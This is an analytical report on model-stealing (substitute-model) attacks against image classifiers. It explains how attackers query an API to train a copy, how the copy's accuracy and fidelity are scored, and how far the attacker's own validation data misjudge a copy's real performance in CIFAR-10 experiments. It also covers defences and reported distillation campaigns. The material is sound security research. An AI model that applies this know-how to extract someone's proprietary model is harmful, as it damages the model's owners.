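# Can an attacker's own validation data predict how well a stolen copy of a model works?

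## Substitute-model attacks and how their success is scored

In a substitute-model attack, an attacker copies a machine learning model by sending it inputs, recording its answers, and training a second model on the recorded pairs. The original is the target model and the copy is the substitute model. Researchers also call the practice model stealing or model extraction, and they use many names for the two models. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists "victim model" and "oracle" among the names for the target, and "knockoff" and "surrogate" among those for the substitute.

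Much of what researchers know about these attacks comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who has trained a substitute needs to know how good it is, but the data needed to measure this usually belong to the target's owner.

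### Why answers are enough to copy a model

Companies commonly offer a trained model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send an input and receive a prediction, often for a fee per request. The customer never sees the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its parameters (the numbers set by training). In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) identify the API as the weak point. The service has to answer queries to be useful, and its answers carry information about how the model behaves.

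A classifier learns from labelled examples, and labelling them often takes expert labour. In a substitute-model attack, the target model provides the labels. The attacker needs only unlabelled inputs, and each query turns one of them into a training example. This spares the attacker much of the owner's expense. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model that cost $61,000 per training run, and adds that finding a good design often costs more than the final run.

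Some attackers want the model itself, to use it without fees or to sell a rival service. Others want a copy for reconnaissance, so they can inspect its parameters and prepare a further attack on the original, such as finding inputs that it will misclassify.

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is also a routine way for developers to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Disputes arise when the outputs belong to someone else. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale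 Distillation Campaigns* (2026). These are the accusers' own accounts, but they suggest that copying through an interface also happens outside research.

### The attack, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of everyday objects, such as mugs, chairs and lamps. The attacker first collects pictures, which need no labels.

Next, the attacker sends the inputs to the target. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send, which fees, daily caps or the fear of detection may limit. Some services return only the most likely label, while others return a confidence score for every class. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that every earlier paper comparing the two found that substitutes trained on scores performed better than those trained on labels.

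The attacker then picks an architecture and trains the substitute, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The architecture can differ from the target's, as long as it accepts the same kind of input and returns the same kind of output. Finally, the attacker evaluates the substitute and decides whether it is good enough.

An attacker can train an accurate substitute with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their substitute reached about 88% accuracy with 250 queries and 93.3% with 4,000. However, they gave the attacker resources that few real attackers would have, namely all 50,000 of the target's training images, without labels, and a training method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images.

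### Four kinds of attacker's data

Researchers therefore classify attacks by the data the attacker holds. Original data come from the same distribution as the target's training data, which roughly means that the same process produced both. For the retailer's classifier, these could be other photographs from the same product catalogue. Problem-domain data, such as home snapshots of mugs, chairs and lamps, show the same subject but come from a different distribution. Non-problem-domain data, such as pictures of dogs, are real but unrelated to the task. Artificial data are generated inputs, such as pictures of mugs from an image generator. An attack is called data-free if it trains its substitute only on artificial data.

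These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues used "original data" only for the examples that trained the target, but their later work also includes unseen examples from the same distribution. This report uses the wider sense because a held-out photograph from the catalogue tests a substitute on the retailer's task whether or not the target trained on it. "Data-free" is also imprecise, since the image generator may have been trained on real pictures.

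Problem-domain data are probably the easiest data for an attacker on an image classifier to get, but researchers have studied them least. Of the 44 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in *Attackers Can Do Better*, 18% used problem-domain data, 33% used original data, and 49% used non-problem-domain data.

### Accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy

Let $f$ be the target and $\hat f$ the substitute. Take $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. In the formulas below, $|\{\dots\}|$ is the number of inputs that meet the condition inside the braces.

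Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true label. For the substitute it is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\lvert\lbrace i : \hat f(x_i) = y_i \rbrace\rvert}{N}.$$

Fidelity is the share on which the substitute gives the same label as the target, right or wrong:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\lvert\lbrace i : f(x_i) = \hat f(x_i) \rbrace\rvert}{N}.$$

Joint accuracy, which *Attackers Can Do Better* introduced, is the share that both models label correctly:

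$$\text{Joint accuracy} = \frac{\lvert\lbrace i : f(x_i) = \hat f(x_i) = y_i \rbrace\rvert}{N}.$$

Here is a made-up test on ten photographs, one of each object.

| Image | True label | Target | Substitute | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | mug, chair, lamp, shoe, clock, key | all correct | all correct | all three scores |
| 7 | bottle | bottle | lamp | none |
| 8 | umbrella | lamp | umbrella | accuracy |
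| 9 | backpack | shoe | shoe | fidelity |
| 10 | telephone | clock | clock | fidelity |

The substitute is right on images 1 to 6 and on image 8, so its accuracy is 7/10. It agrees with the target on images 1 to 6, 9 and 10, so its fidelity is 8/10. Images 1 to 6 are the only ones that both models get right, so joint accuracy is 6/10.

The target's accuracy in this example is also 7/10, even though the two models disagree on images 7 and 8. Fidelity minus joint accuracy, here 2/10, is the share of images on which the substitute copied a mistake. The substitute reproduced two of the target's three mistakes and six of its seven correct answers. The gap between these two rates is much wider for real substitutes. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies on original data with the target's own architecture, the copies matched at least 94% of the target's correct answers and at most about half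 of its errors.

An attacker needs true labels to compute accuracy or joint accuracy, but only the target's answers to compute fidelity. An attacker with enough queries left can therefore compute fidelity on any inputs.

Another score, transferability, is the share of adversarial examples made using the substitute that also fool the target. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

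### Which score belongs to which goal

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker might have, including task accuracy extraction and fidelity extraction. In task accuracy extraction, the substitute should do the target's job at least as well as the target, and it is scored on accuracy. In fidelity extraction, the substitute should reproduce the target's behavior, including its mistakes, and it is scored on fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes accuracy as measured against the true label and fidelity as measured against the target's label. The two goals conflict wherever the target is wrong. The substitute gained accuracy but lost fidelity on image 8, where it avoided the target's error, and the reverse happened on images 9 and 10, where it repeated the target's errors.

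An attacker who wants a working product will care mainly about the copy's accuracy. Fidelity matters more for reconnaissance, because adversarial examples are more likely to transfer between models that behave alike. An attacker doing reconnaissance may also measure transferability directly.

The third goal, functionally equivalent extraction, requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input. Such a substitute has a fidelity of 1 on any data. However, a fidelity of 1 on a finite test does not prove equivalence, because the models may differ on untested inputs. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when the parameters of both are known, so there is no known efficient method that works in all cases.

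Ordinary training does not produce an exact copy of the target. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker the target's exact training set and settings for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Training uses random starting parameters and a random order of examples, and copies that differed from the target only in these two ways reached 93.4% fidelity on test images. Fixing both raised fidelity only to 93.7%, because small variations in the hardware's arithmetic remained. On random noise, fidelity fell to between 59% and 66%.

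The models were the same in both measurements, and only the inputs changed. Fidelity and accuracy scores both depend on the distribution of inputs used to measure them, and Jagielski and colleagues include that distribution in their definition of the fidelity goal.

### Validation data and test data

Machine learning developers typically divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set, which the model does not train on, to compare settings and decide when to stop training. The developer holds back the test set until the end, then uses it to estimate how well the finished model will do on new cases. Normally all three come from one collection, divided at random, so the validation score is a fair forecast of the test score, though it tends to be slightly high because the developer picked the settings that did best on the validation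 set.

A substitute-model attack involves two collections of data, the attacker's own and the original data that defines the target's task. The attacker divides their own data into a training part and a validation part. The validation score is the substitute's accuracy or fidelity on the validation part. The test score is its accuracy or fidelity on held-out original data, and it stands here for the real success of the attack because the target's task is defined by that data. The validation-test gap is the validation score minus the test score. If the retailer's attacker measures a fidelity of 75% on home snapshots and the substitute would score 85% on catalogue photographs, the gap is minus 10 percentage points and the attacker underestimates the copy. A positive gap means that the attacker overestimates it.

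Researchers can compute both the validation score and the test score because they train the target themselves and so have its data. Their papers normally report the test score. A real attacker usually has no such test set, because the training data are private and a commercial provider may not disclose even what task the model was trained for. In their guidelines for evaluating these attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues accept that a substitute's accuracy on the original task may be impossible to measure when the target is a deployed service. They recommend counting validation queries in the attacker's budget, since the attacker is left with the validation score, which requires extra queries when the target must label the validation inputs. An attacker who trains on 1,000 answers and checks the result on another 5,000 has sent 6,000 queries.

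If the attacker has the original data, the stolen copy's validation score should be close to its test score, because both are measured on data from the same distribution. This isn't guaranteed with other data, and in experiments on CIFAR-10, Oliynyk and colleagues found validation scores both above and below the test scores.

### What depends on the score

An attacker has reason to keep querying while the score is still rising, and to stop and use the copy once it levels off at a good value. If the score underestimates the copy, the attacker may pay for unnecessary queries, at some added risk of detection, or discard a substitute that works. If it overestimates the copy, the attacker may launch a service on a model that fails with real customers. The agencies' advisory reports that the companies it accuses run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures in the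 answers they collect. If that is accurate, at least some attackers check their material carefully.

The owner has to judge how serious the threat is from traffic, without seeing the substitute or the data behind it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the data harvested by distillers has fallen by around 90 to 99%. This figure measures how much material attackers obtain, not the quality of a model trained on the remainder, which might still be high if a few thousand well-chosen queries can work as well as they did against CIFAR-10. Owners can better estimate the damage a given attack could do by attacking their own model and scoring the substitute on the original data, which they have. To predict whether an attacker would recognise their success and act on it, the owner would also need the score on the attacker's data.

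## What the attacker's validation score measures

The validation score estimates how well the substitute would do on more inputs from the attacker's own collection. Using it to forecast the test score assumes that the substitute would do about as well on the original data.

### From a collection of images to a score

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) describe an attack in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that they later published as ActiveThief. It assumes a large public collection of images and a fixed number of queries. Before any training, the attacker uses 20% of the queries to send randomly drawn validation images to the target, and stores the answers. Another 10% are used for a random first batch of training images. The attacker trains a substitute on that batch, uses it to choose the next images to query, adds the new answers to the training data and trains again.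 With 20,000 queries and ten rounds, this comes to 4,000 validation images, 2,000 images in the first batch and 1,400 in each round.

The attacker also uses the validation answers to decide when to stop training. A network passes over its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. If it trains for too long, it may memorise its examples and do worse on new ones. Pal and colleagues score the substitute on the validation images after every epoch, for up to 1,000 epochs. For image classifiers, they stop after 100 epochs without improvement and keep the version with the best score. Their score is the F1 measure, which combines two kinds of error for each class (missing its members and including non-members), but they compute it from the target's answers, as one would compute fidelity.

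Attackers use the same held-out images to choose settings. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues split each attacker's dataset into 45,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. They used the validation scores to choose every setting, including how many images to query in the first batch and how many rounds to run after it.

The attacker should pick validation images at random. In Pal and colleagues' algorithm, the attacker often picks training images because the substitute's predictions for them are uncertain. Validation images picked the same way would be unusually hard, and the score would be too low even for the attacker's own collection. The score can also be too high if near-copies of an image end up in both the training and validation parts. Suppose the retailer's attacker has ten snapshots of one mug and puts seven in the training part and three in the validation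 part. The substitute may recognise that mug from training, and the score would then be too high for mugs that weren't in the training images.

### Whose labels the score uses

An attacker can measure fidelity using only the target's answers, but measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which an attacker who scraped pictures from the web may have to add by hand.

Non-problem-domain data may have no true label. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a general collection with 1,000 categories, to attack classifiers for CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. A photograph of a volcano belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the target still assigns it to one. Jindal and colleagues replaced ImageNet's labels with the target's answers, so the "validation accuracy" they monitored is fidelity in the sense used here.

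For generated images, the prompt can serve as the label. Oliynyk and colleagues made their artificial data with Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from text, and labeled an image made from the prompt "swan photo" as a bird. Such a label is wrong if the generator draws something other than what the prompt asked for. The three target models in the study gave the label implied by the prompt on 88%, 91% and 97% of the generated validation images. The remaining cases may be mistakes by the target or wrong labels.

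Accuracy and fidelity can differ a good deal on the same validation images. One substitute, trained on the least accurate target's answers to 1,000 generated images, reached 93% accuracy but 89% fidelity on held-out generated images. Another was trained on the same target's answers to 45,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. It reached 67% accuracy but 76% fidelity on held-out CINIC-10 images. An attacker who wants a working product and one who wants a faithful replica could therefore judge the same experiment quite differently.

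### Sampling error

A validation score can be wrong for four reasons. The held-out inputs are a limited sample, the attacker may have picked the best of many candidate copies, the inputs may come from a different distribution than the original data, and the target model may have given false answers. Holding out more inputs reduces the sampling and selection errors, but not the errors caused by a different distribution or false answers.

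Sampling error is the easiest to calculate. Let $p$ be the score the substitute would get on an unlimited supply of inputs from the attacker's source, and let $n$ be the number of held-out inputs. The standard error, which measures how far the observed score typically strays from $p$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of random draws, the observed score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. If $p = 0.90$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points and the 95% range is plus or minus 0.8 points. If $p = 0.70$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is 3.2 points and the range is plus or minus 6. The attacker does not know $p$, but substituting the observed score usually gives nearly the same range.

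| Held-out inputs | 95% range if the true score is 70% | 95% range if the true score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.4 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| 3,000 | ±1.6 points | ±1.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points | ±0.8 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. Two hundred snapshots of 20 mugs carry less information than 200 snapshots of different mugs, because a substitute that gets one picture of a mug wrong will probably get other pictures of that mug wrong too.

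The rows for 200 and 1,000 inputs may be closer to practice than the row for 5,000. In their guidelines for evaluating attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed models in which some allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100. An attacker with 1,000 queries who holds out 20%, as Pal and colleagues do, has 200 validation answers. With 100 queries, the attacker has only 20, and the range around a true score of 70% is about plus or minus 20 points. An attacker can use a score that imprecise to detect a complete failure, but can learn little else from it.

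### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose an attacker trains 20 substitutes with different settings, and all 20 have a true score of 70% on data like the attacker's. The attacker scores each on 200 held-out images. By luck, some will score above 70% and others below, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest score.

If the 20 errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero. The expected score of the winner is then

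$$70\% + 1.87 \times 3.24 \approx 76\%.$$

The attacker believes the search has found a copy 6 points better than the typical candidate, but the copy is no better. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of scoring above 75.3%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 5,000 held-out images and a true score of 90%, the same search would inflate the winning score by only 0.8 points.

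These figures are upper estimates for a real attack, because attackers normally score all the candidates on the same images. Most substitutes will get an unusually hard image wrong, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If the errors have a common correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would cut the 6 points to 3. The substitute after epoch 300 is nearly the same model as after epoch 299, so checking hundreds of epochs inflates the score much less than checking hundreds of candidates with independent errors would.

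Selecting the candidate with the highest validation score is still worthwhile, because when the candidates differ, the winner is usually one of the better ones. Only the estimate of the winner's performance is biased. The attacker can remove this bias by scoring the winner once on a second set of held-out images. Oliynyk and colleagues, as researchers, did the equivalent by using 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the final evaluation. A real attacker would have to build the second set from their own collection and, to measure fidelity, pay for more answers from the original model.

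A second set from the attacker's collection would not correct for a difference in distribution. With 5,000 home snapshots, the retailer's attacker can estimate the copy's score on home snapshots to within about a point, but still not know its score on catalogue photographs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, validation accuracy ranged from about 20 points too low to 29 points too high, far more than sampling or selection could explain with 5,000 images.

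### What validation queries cost

Each validation answer uses a query that could have produced a training example. Pal and colleagues take their validation queries out of the total budget. Jindal and colleagues do the same, setting aside 3,000 of 30,000 queries and using the rest for training in ten rounds of 2,700. Their copy of the model is a group of five networks that vote on each label. In each round, Jindal and colleagues keep the version of each network with the best validation score, as an attacker without a test set would have to.

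Oliynyk and colleagues count queries less strictly in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They report budgets of 1,000 to 45,000 queries, which cover the training images but not a fixed set of 5,000 validation images. If the target labels those too, the largest attack grows by 11%, to 50,000 queries, and the smallest grows sixfold, to 6,000. When they compare their results with earlier work, they group their 1,000-query attacks with others that used fewer than 2,500 queries. Counting the validation queries would move their attacks into the next group. The team later recommended counting validation queries and cited Jindal and colleagues as the example to follow.

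An attacker who has true labels can choose settings by validation accuracy, which requires no queries to the target. Generated images come with labels from their prompts, so a data-free attack could stay within 1,000 queries and still have 5,000 images for validation. The attacker would then have no fidelity score and would be relying on the images to match their prompts.

When an attacker has a limited number of answers, holding out more of them for validation gives a better estimate of the copy but leaves fewer for training it. When Pal and colleagues raised the total budget for CIFAR-10 from 20,000 to 30,000, which added 8,000 training answers, fidelity on the target's test data rose from about 73% to 78% with their better methods of choosing images. At the larger budget, they held out 6,000 answers for validation. Training on those too might have added a few more points, but the attacker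 would then have had no good way to decide when to stop training. One compromise is to use the held-out answers to choose the settings, then retrain on all the answers. The final copy is probably a little better than the one the attacker scored, but it has no held-out score.

### Choosing a checkpoint without real data

Many data-free attacks train an image generator alongside the substitute. The generator makes images, the target labels them, the substitute learns from the labels, and the generator adapts to the updated substitute. This repeats for thousands of steps, and a checkpoint is the substitute saved at one of them. The attacker has to choose which checkpoint to keep without any real images to test them on.

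Scores on generated images are a poor guide to how well the stolen copy, or substitute, works on real ones. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in earlier attacks, whose generators learn to make images that the current substitute classifies with confidence. The target will often agree with the substitute on these images even when the two disagree on real test images. A high score may therefore reflect how easy the generated images are.

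Pei and colleagues train their generator to produce images near the boundaries between classes, where the substitute is unsure and more likely to disagree with the target. These images are more useful for training, but a validation score computed on them would probably be too low. The same copy could score well or badly depending on what its generator was trained to make. Scores from different checkpoints may also not be comparable, because the generator changes between them. An attacker could avoid this by setting aside one batch of generated images at the start and scoring every checkpoint on it. Oliynyk and colleagues had such a fixed set, since they generated all their artificial images with a finished model before training any substitute.

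It is easier for a researcher to measure every checkpoint on the original test data and report the best. Suppose a copy's test accuracy moves between 68% and 74% during training. The researcher reports 74%, but an attacker who cannot see these scores may choose a checkpoint that scores 69%. The reported figure would then overstate what the attack achieves in practice, even though the researcher measured it on the right data.

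It is unclear how common this practice is among data-free papers. Pei and colleagues report accuracy on the real test set, but their algorithm does not choose between checkpoints. It runs until it has used up its query budget and returns the final substitute, which a real attacker could also do. Measuring a finished copy on test data is ordinary evaluation, and it becomes a problem only when researchers also use the test scores to choose which copy to keep. A reader can tell whether they did so only from the paper's stated procedure or its code.

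### When the target gives false answers

Some defences deliberately change the target's answers, so the attacker can't always assume they are the target's real predictions. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) observe that attackers without the original data send inputs unlike those the target was trained on. Their defence gives correct answers to familiar inputs and wrong answers to unfamiliar ones.

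To tell the two apart, the defence looks at the target's confidence in its most likely class. A classifier tends to be confident on inputs like its training data, and Kariyappa and Qureshi sharpen the difference by training the target to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when it sees examples from an unrelated dataset. If the highest confidence is above a threshold $\tau$, the customer gets the target's real prediction. Below it, the answer comes from a second network, which Kariyappa and Qureshi have trained to give the correct class a low probability. In simplified form, with $f$ for the target and $m$ for the misinformation network, the service returns

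$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the target's highest confidence on } x \text{ exceeds } \tau, \\ m(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The actual defence switches gradually between the two networks around the threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that it lowered the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 40%, while lowering accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%. On Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs, copies reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that left the target about equally accurate.

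Those figures describe the copy's performance on the target's real task. The effect on the attacker's validation score is inferred from the design. The attacker sends training and validation images to the same service, so both sets of answers come from $g$. Since $m$ is a fixed network, its false answers follow a pattern that a substitute can learn, and the substitute may predict the false answers to the validation images too. The attacker would see a high score, but it would measure the copy's fidelity to $g$ rather than its performance on the real task.

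Suppose the retailer's attacker holds out 100 snapshots and the service gives false answers for 80 of them. The substitute reproduces 68 of the false answers and 17 of the 20 genuine ones, so the attacker records a fidelity of 85%. But wherever the substitute copied a false answer, it disagrees with the classifier's real prediction. Its true fidelity on the 100 snapshots is therefore between 17% and 29%, and it reaches 29% only if the substitute matches the real prediction on all 12 snapshots where it failed to copy the false answer. Random false answers would deceive the attacker less, because no substitute could predict them on new images and the attacker would see from the low score that something was wrong.

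True labels give an attacker some protection, because the attacker can check the service's answers against them. A commercial classifier that gets most pictures of mugs wrong should arouse suspicion, although the pictures might just be hard for it. An attacker using unrelated images, which the defence is most likely to flag, cannot make this check.

How widely such a defence would work is less certain. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) lists adaptive misinformation among defences that it says require a lot of computation and have unfavourable trade-offs, whereas Kariyappa and Qureshi put the extra computation at less than double. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that if systems that monitor queries for signs of an attack flagged problem-domain images, they would harm honest customers who send similar pictures. Adaptive misinformation should have the same problem when honest customers send unfamiliar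 inputs. If the retailer's customers upload home snapshots, the service cannot give false answers to such pictures without failing those customers.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested two milder defences, one that slightly alters the inputs before classification and one that alters the outputs. They allowed each to change about 1% of the target's labels, because they considered more unacceptable where quality matters. In most cases, the substitute's performance fell by no more than 1%. The validation score would hardly change either, because false answers to 1% of the validation images can move fidelity by at most one percentage point. They conclude that no current defence of this kind can protect an image classifier that returns only labels. That conclusion is broader than the test, which did not include a defence like adaptive misinformation that gives false answers only to unfamiliar inputs.

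## An experiment with harder, equal and easier data

Oliynyk and colleagues measured how much a difference in distribution distorts the validation score. In CIFAR-10 experiments presented at SaTML 2025, a peer-reviewed conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, they ran the same attack with three collections of images. They scored the copies on images held out from the attacker's collection and on CIFAR-10's test images.

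### Three targets for one task

The smallest of the three targets, SimpleNet, has about 5.5 million parameters and labels 91.76% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The other two use ResNet-34, a larger design with about 21 million parameters. The researchers trained one from scratch, meaning from random starting parameters, and it reached 93.61%. They started the other from parameters already trained on ImageNet, and it reached 97.14%.

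The targets returned only the most likely label for each image. The attacker sent 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 45,000 images and used the labels to train a substitute. The substitute was either a SimpleNet trained from scratch or a ResNet-34 or shallower ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The team tried four ways of choosing the queries and trained 180 substitutes in total against each target. The test scores below come from attacks with randomly chosen queries.

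Oliynyk's diploma thesis *Man of Steal* (2023), which reports the same three target accuracies, describes the preparation in more detail. For each substitute design and each collection of images, Oliynyk tried between 6 and 36 combinations of training settings, using 45,000 queries and 25 epochs for each. Oliynyk then chose the combination with the highest fidelity on the attacker's validation images and trained the final substitutes with it for up to 100 epochs. Oliynyk did all this tuning against the SimpleNet target and reused the settings for the other targets and for smaller budgets. Some of those copies might have scored higher if they had been tuned separately.

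CIFAR-10 is a conventional choice of task. In their later guidelines, Oliynyk and colleagues report that 45 of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST or the handwritten digits of MNIST. They also warn that results may not carry over from one dataset to another. For example, an attack that queries the target with random noise worked on MNIST classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10 ones. The sizes of the gaps below may therefore be specific to CIFAR-10.

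### The attacker's three collections

The attacker with original data has CIFAR-10 itself. Oliynyk describes the same split into training and validation images for this attacker as for the targets, so the attacker apparently has the same images that the target trained on. That assumption is generous to the attacker, but the validation score is still fair because neither the target nor the copy trained on the 5,000 validation images.

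For problem-domain data, the researchers used CINIC-10. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, like CIFAR-10's, but often show objects in busier scenes. CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10's images, so Oliynyk removed them, which left about 70,000 of the 90,000 images in each part of the dataset. Otherwise, some of the attacker's validation images would have been original data, and the difference between the two scores would probably have looked smaller than it is.

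The artificial collection consists of 50,000 Stable Diffusion images, 5,000 per class, which Oliynyk shrank from 512 by 512 pixels to CIFAR-10's size. Some have errors, such as a deer with two heads and a dog generated from a prompt for a cat. To test the more successful images, Oliynyk showed 241 people ten pairs of pictures, each with one real and one generated image, and asked which was real. They averaged about 4.8 correct answers, no better than guessing. The survey does not describe the whole collection, but it suggests that an attacker who looks through a few good examples may see nothing wrong with them.

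The researchers describe CINIC-10 as more complex than CIFAR-10 and the generated images as less complex. They infer this mainly from how well the copies score on each dataset, not from a separate measurement of difficulty.

### Fidelity on both sets of images

The table gives validation and test fidelity at the smallest and largest budgets. The last column gives the validation-test gap in percentage points, which is negative when the attacker underestimates the copy's fidelity.

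| Attacker's data | Target | Queries | Validation fidelity | Test fidelity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 1,000 | 66.28% | 68.76% | −2.5 |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 45,000 | 76.02% | 87.83% | −11.8 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 1,000 | 67.70% | 71.49% | −3.8 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 45,000 | 77.88% | 89.64% | −11.8 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 1,000 | 72.18% | 73.41% | −1.2 |
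| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 45,000 | 83.48% | 91.76% | −8.3 |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 1,000 | 88.66% | 65.86% | +22.8 |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 45,000 | 90.80% | 78.78% | +12.0 |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, from scratch | 1,000 | 91.22% | 66.32% | +24.9 |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, from scratch | 45,000 | 92.94% | 77.28% | +15.7 |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 1,000 | 95.50% | 67.10% | +28.4 |
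| Artificial | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 45,000 | 97.50% | 74.00% | +23.5 |

The attacker with CINIC-10 underestimates how well the copy works in every row, and the attacker with generated images overestimates it. The same holds at the three budgets in between, so the gap is negative in all 15 combinations of target and budget for CINIC-10 and positive in all 15 for the generated images.

The researchers do not say which design the substitute used when they compare the two scores, but the test scores match those they report for ResNet-18. They report only test scores for the other two designs.

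Chance could explain very few of these gaps. The validation and test images are separate samples, so the standard error of the gap combines the errors of both scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{validation}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2}.$$

With 5,000 validation images and 10,000 test images, the 95% range for sampling error is ±1.6 points for the copy of SimpleNet made with 1,000 CINIC-10 queries. Its gap of −2.5 points is just outside that range. For the copy of the pre-trained target made with the same number of queries, the range is ±1.5 points, so the gap of −1.2 points could be due to chance. The gaps at 45,000 queries are many times larger than the sampling error.

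The CINIC-10 validation set may have been larger than the 5,000 images the researchers state. A score on 5,000 images must be a multiple of 0.02 percentage points, but several CINIC-10 scores, such as a validation accuracy of 65.51%, are not. More images would make the sampling error even smaller.

Sampling error does not include the randomness of training. The researchers give a single figure for each configuration, with no error bars, so their results don't show how much a score would change if they trained the same copy again. This randomness is unlikely to explain gaps of 12 or 28 points that are all in the same direction, but it might explain differences of a point or two.

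### How the gaps change with more queries

With CINIC-10, the underestimate grows as the attacker sends more queries. For the SimpleNet target, the gap goes from −2.5 points at 1,000 queries to −9.1 at 5,000, −11.0 at 10,000, −11.4 at 20,000 and −11.8 at 45,000. The gaps for the other two targets also grow at every step. For all three targets, more than half of the change happens between 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

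With generated images, the overestimate shrinks. It falls at every step for both the SimpleNet target, from 22.8 points to 12.0, and the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, from 24.9 to 15.7. For the pre-trained target, it falls from 28.4 points to 24.3 at 5,000 queries, rises to 27.9 at 20,000 and ends at 23.5.

Both trends occur because the copies improved faster on the original data than on the attacker's data. Between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, the CINIC-10 copies gained 18 to 19 points of test fidelity but only 10 to 11 points of validation fidelity. The artificial copies gained 7 to 13 points on the test images and about 2 on the validation images. This difference widens the gap between the two scores when the validation score starts below the test score, and slowly narrows it when the validation score starts far above.

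The gap at a single query budget is therefore a poor measure of how much harder or easier the attacker's data are. A researcher who had tested only 1,000 queries might have concluded that CINIC-10 gives a nearly correct estimate of fidelity. The attacker's estimate is closest when the copy is still mediocre and becomes too pessimistic as the copy improves.

For the artificial data, the validation score also varies by only about 2 points for each target as the number of queries grows 45-fold. An attacker relying on that score would think the copy was nearly finished after 1,000 queries, when its actual fidelity was about 66%.

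### Larger errors in accuracy

An attacker who scores the copy on accuracy makes a larger mistake than one who scores it on fidelity. These are the figures at 45,000 queries, with the fidelity gap repeated for comparison.

| Attacker's data | Target | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 67.24% | 87.59% | −20.4 | −11.8 |
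| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 71.02% | 89.43% | −18.4 | −11.8 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 77.50% | 91.44% | −13.9 | −8.3 |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 93.34% | 78.88% | +14.5 | +12.0 |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, from scratch | 95.08% | 77.10% | +18.0 | +15.7 |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.74% | 73.81% | +23.9 | +23.5 |

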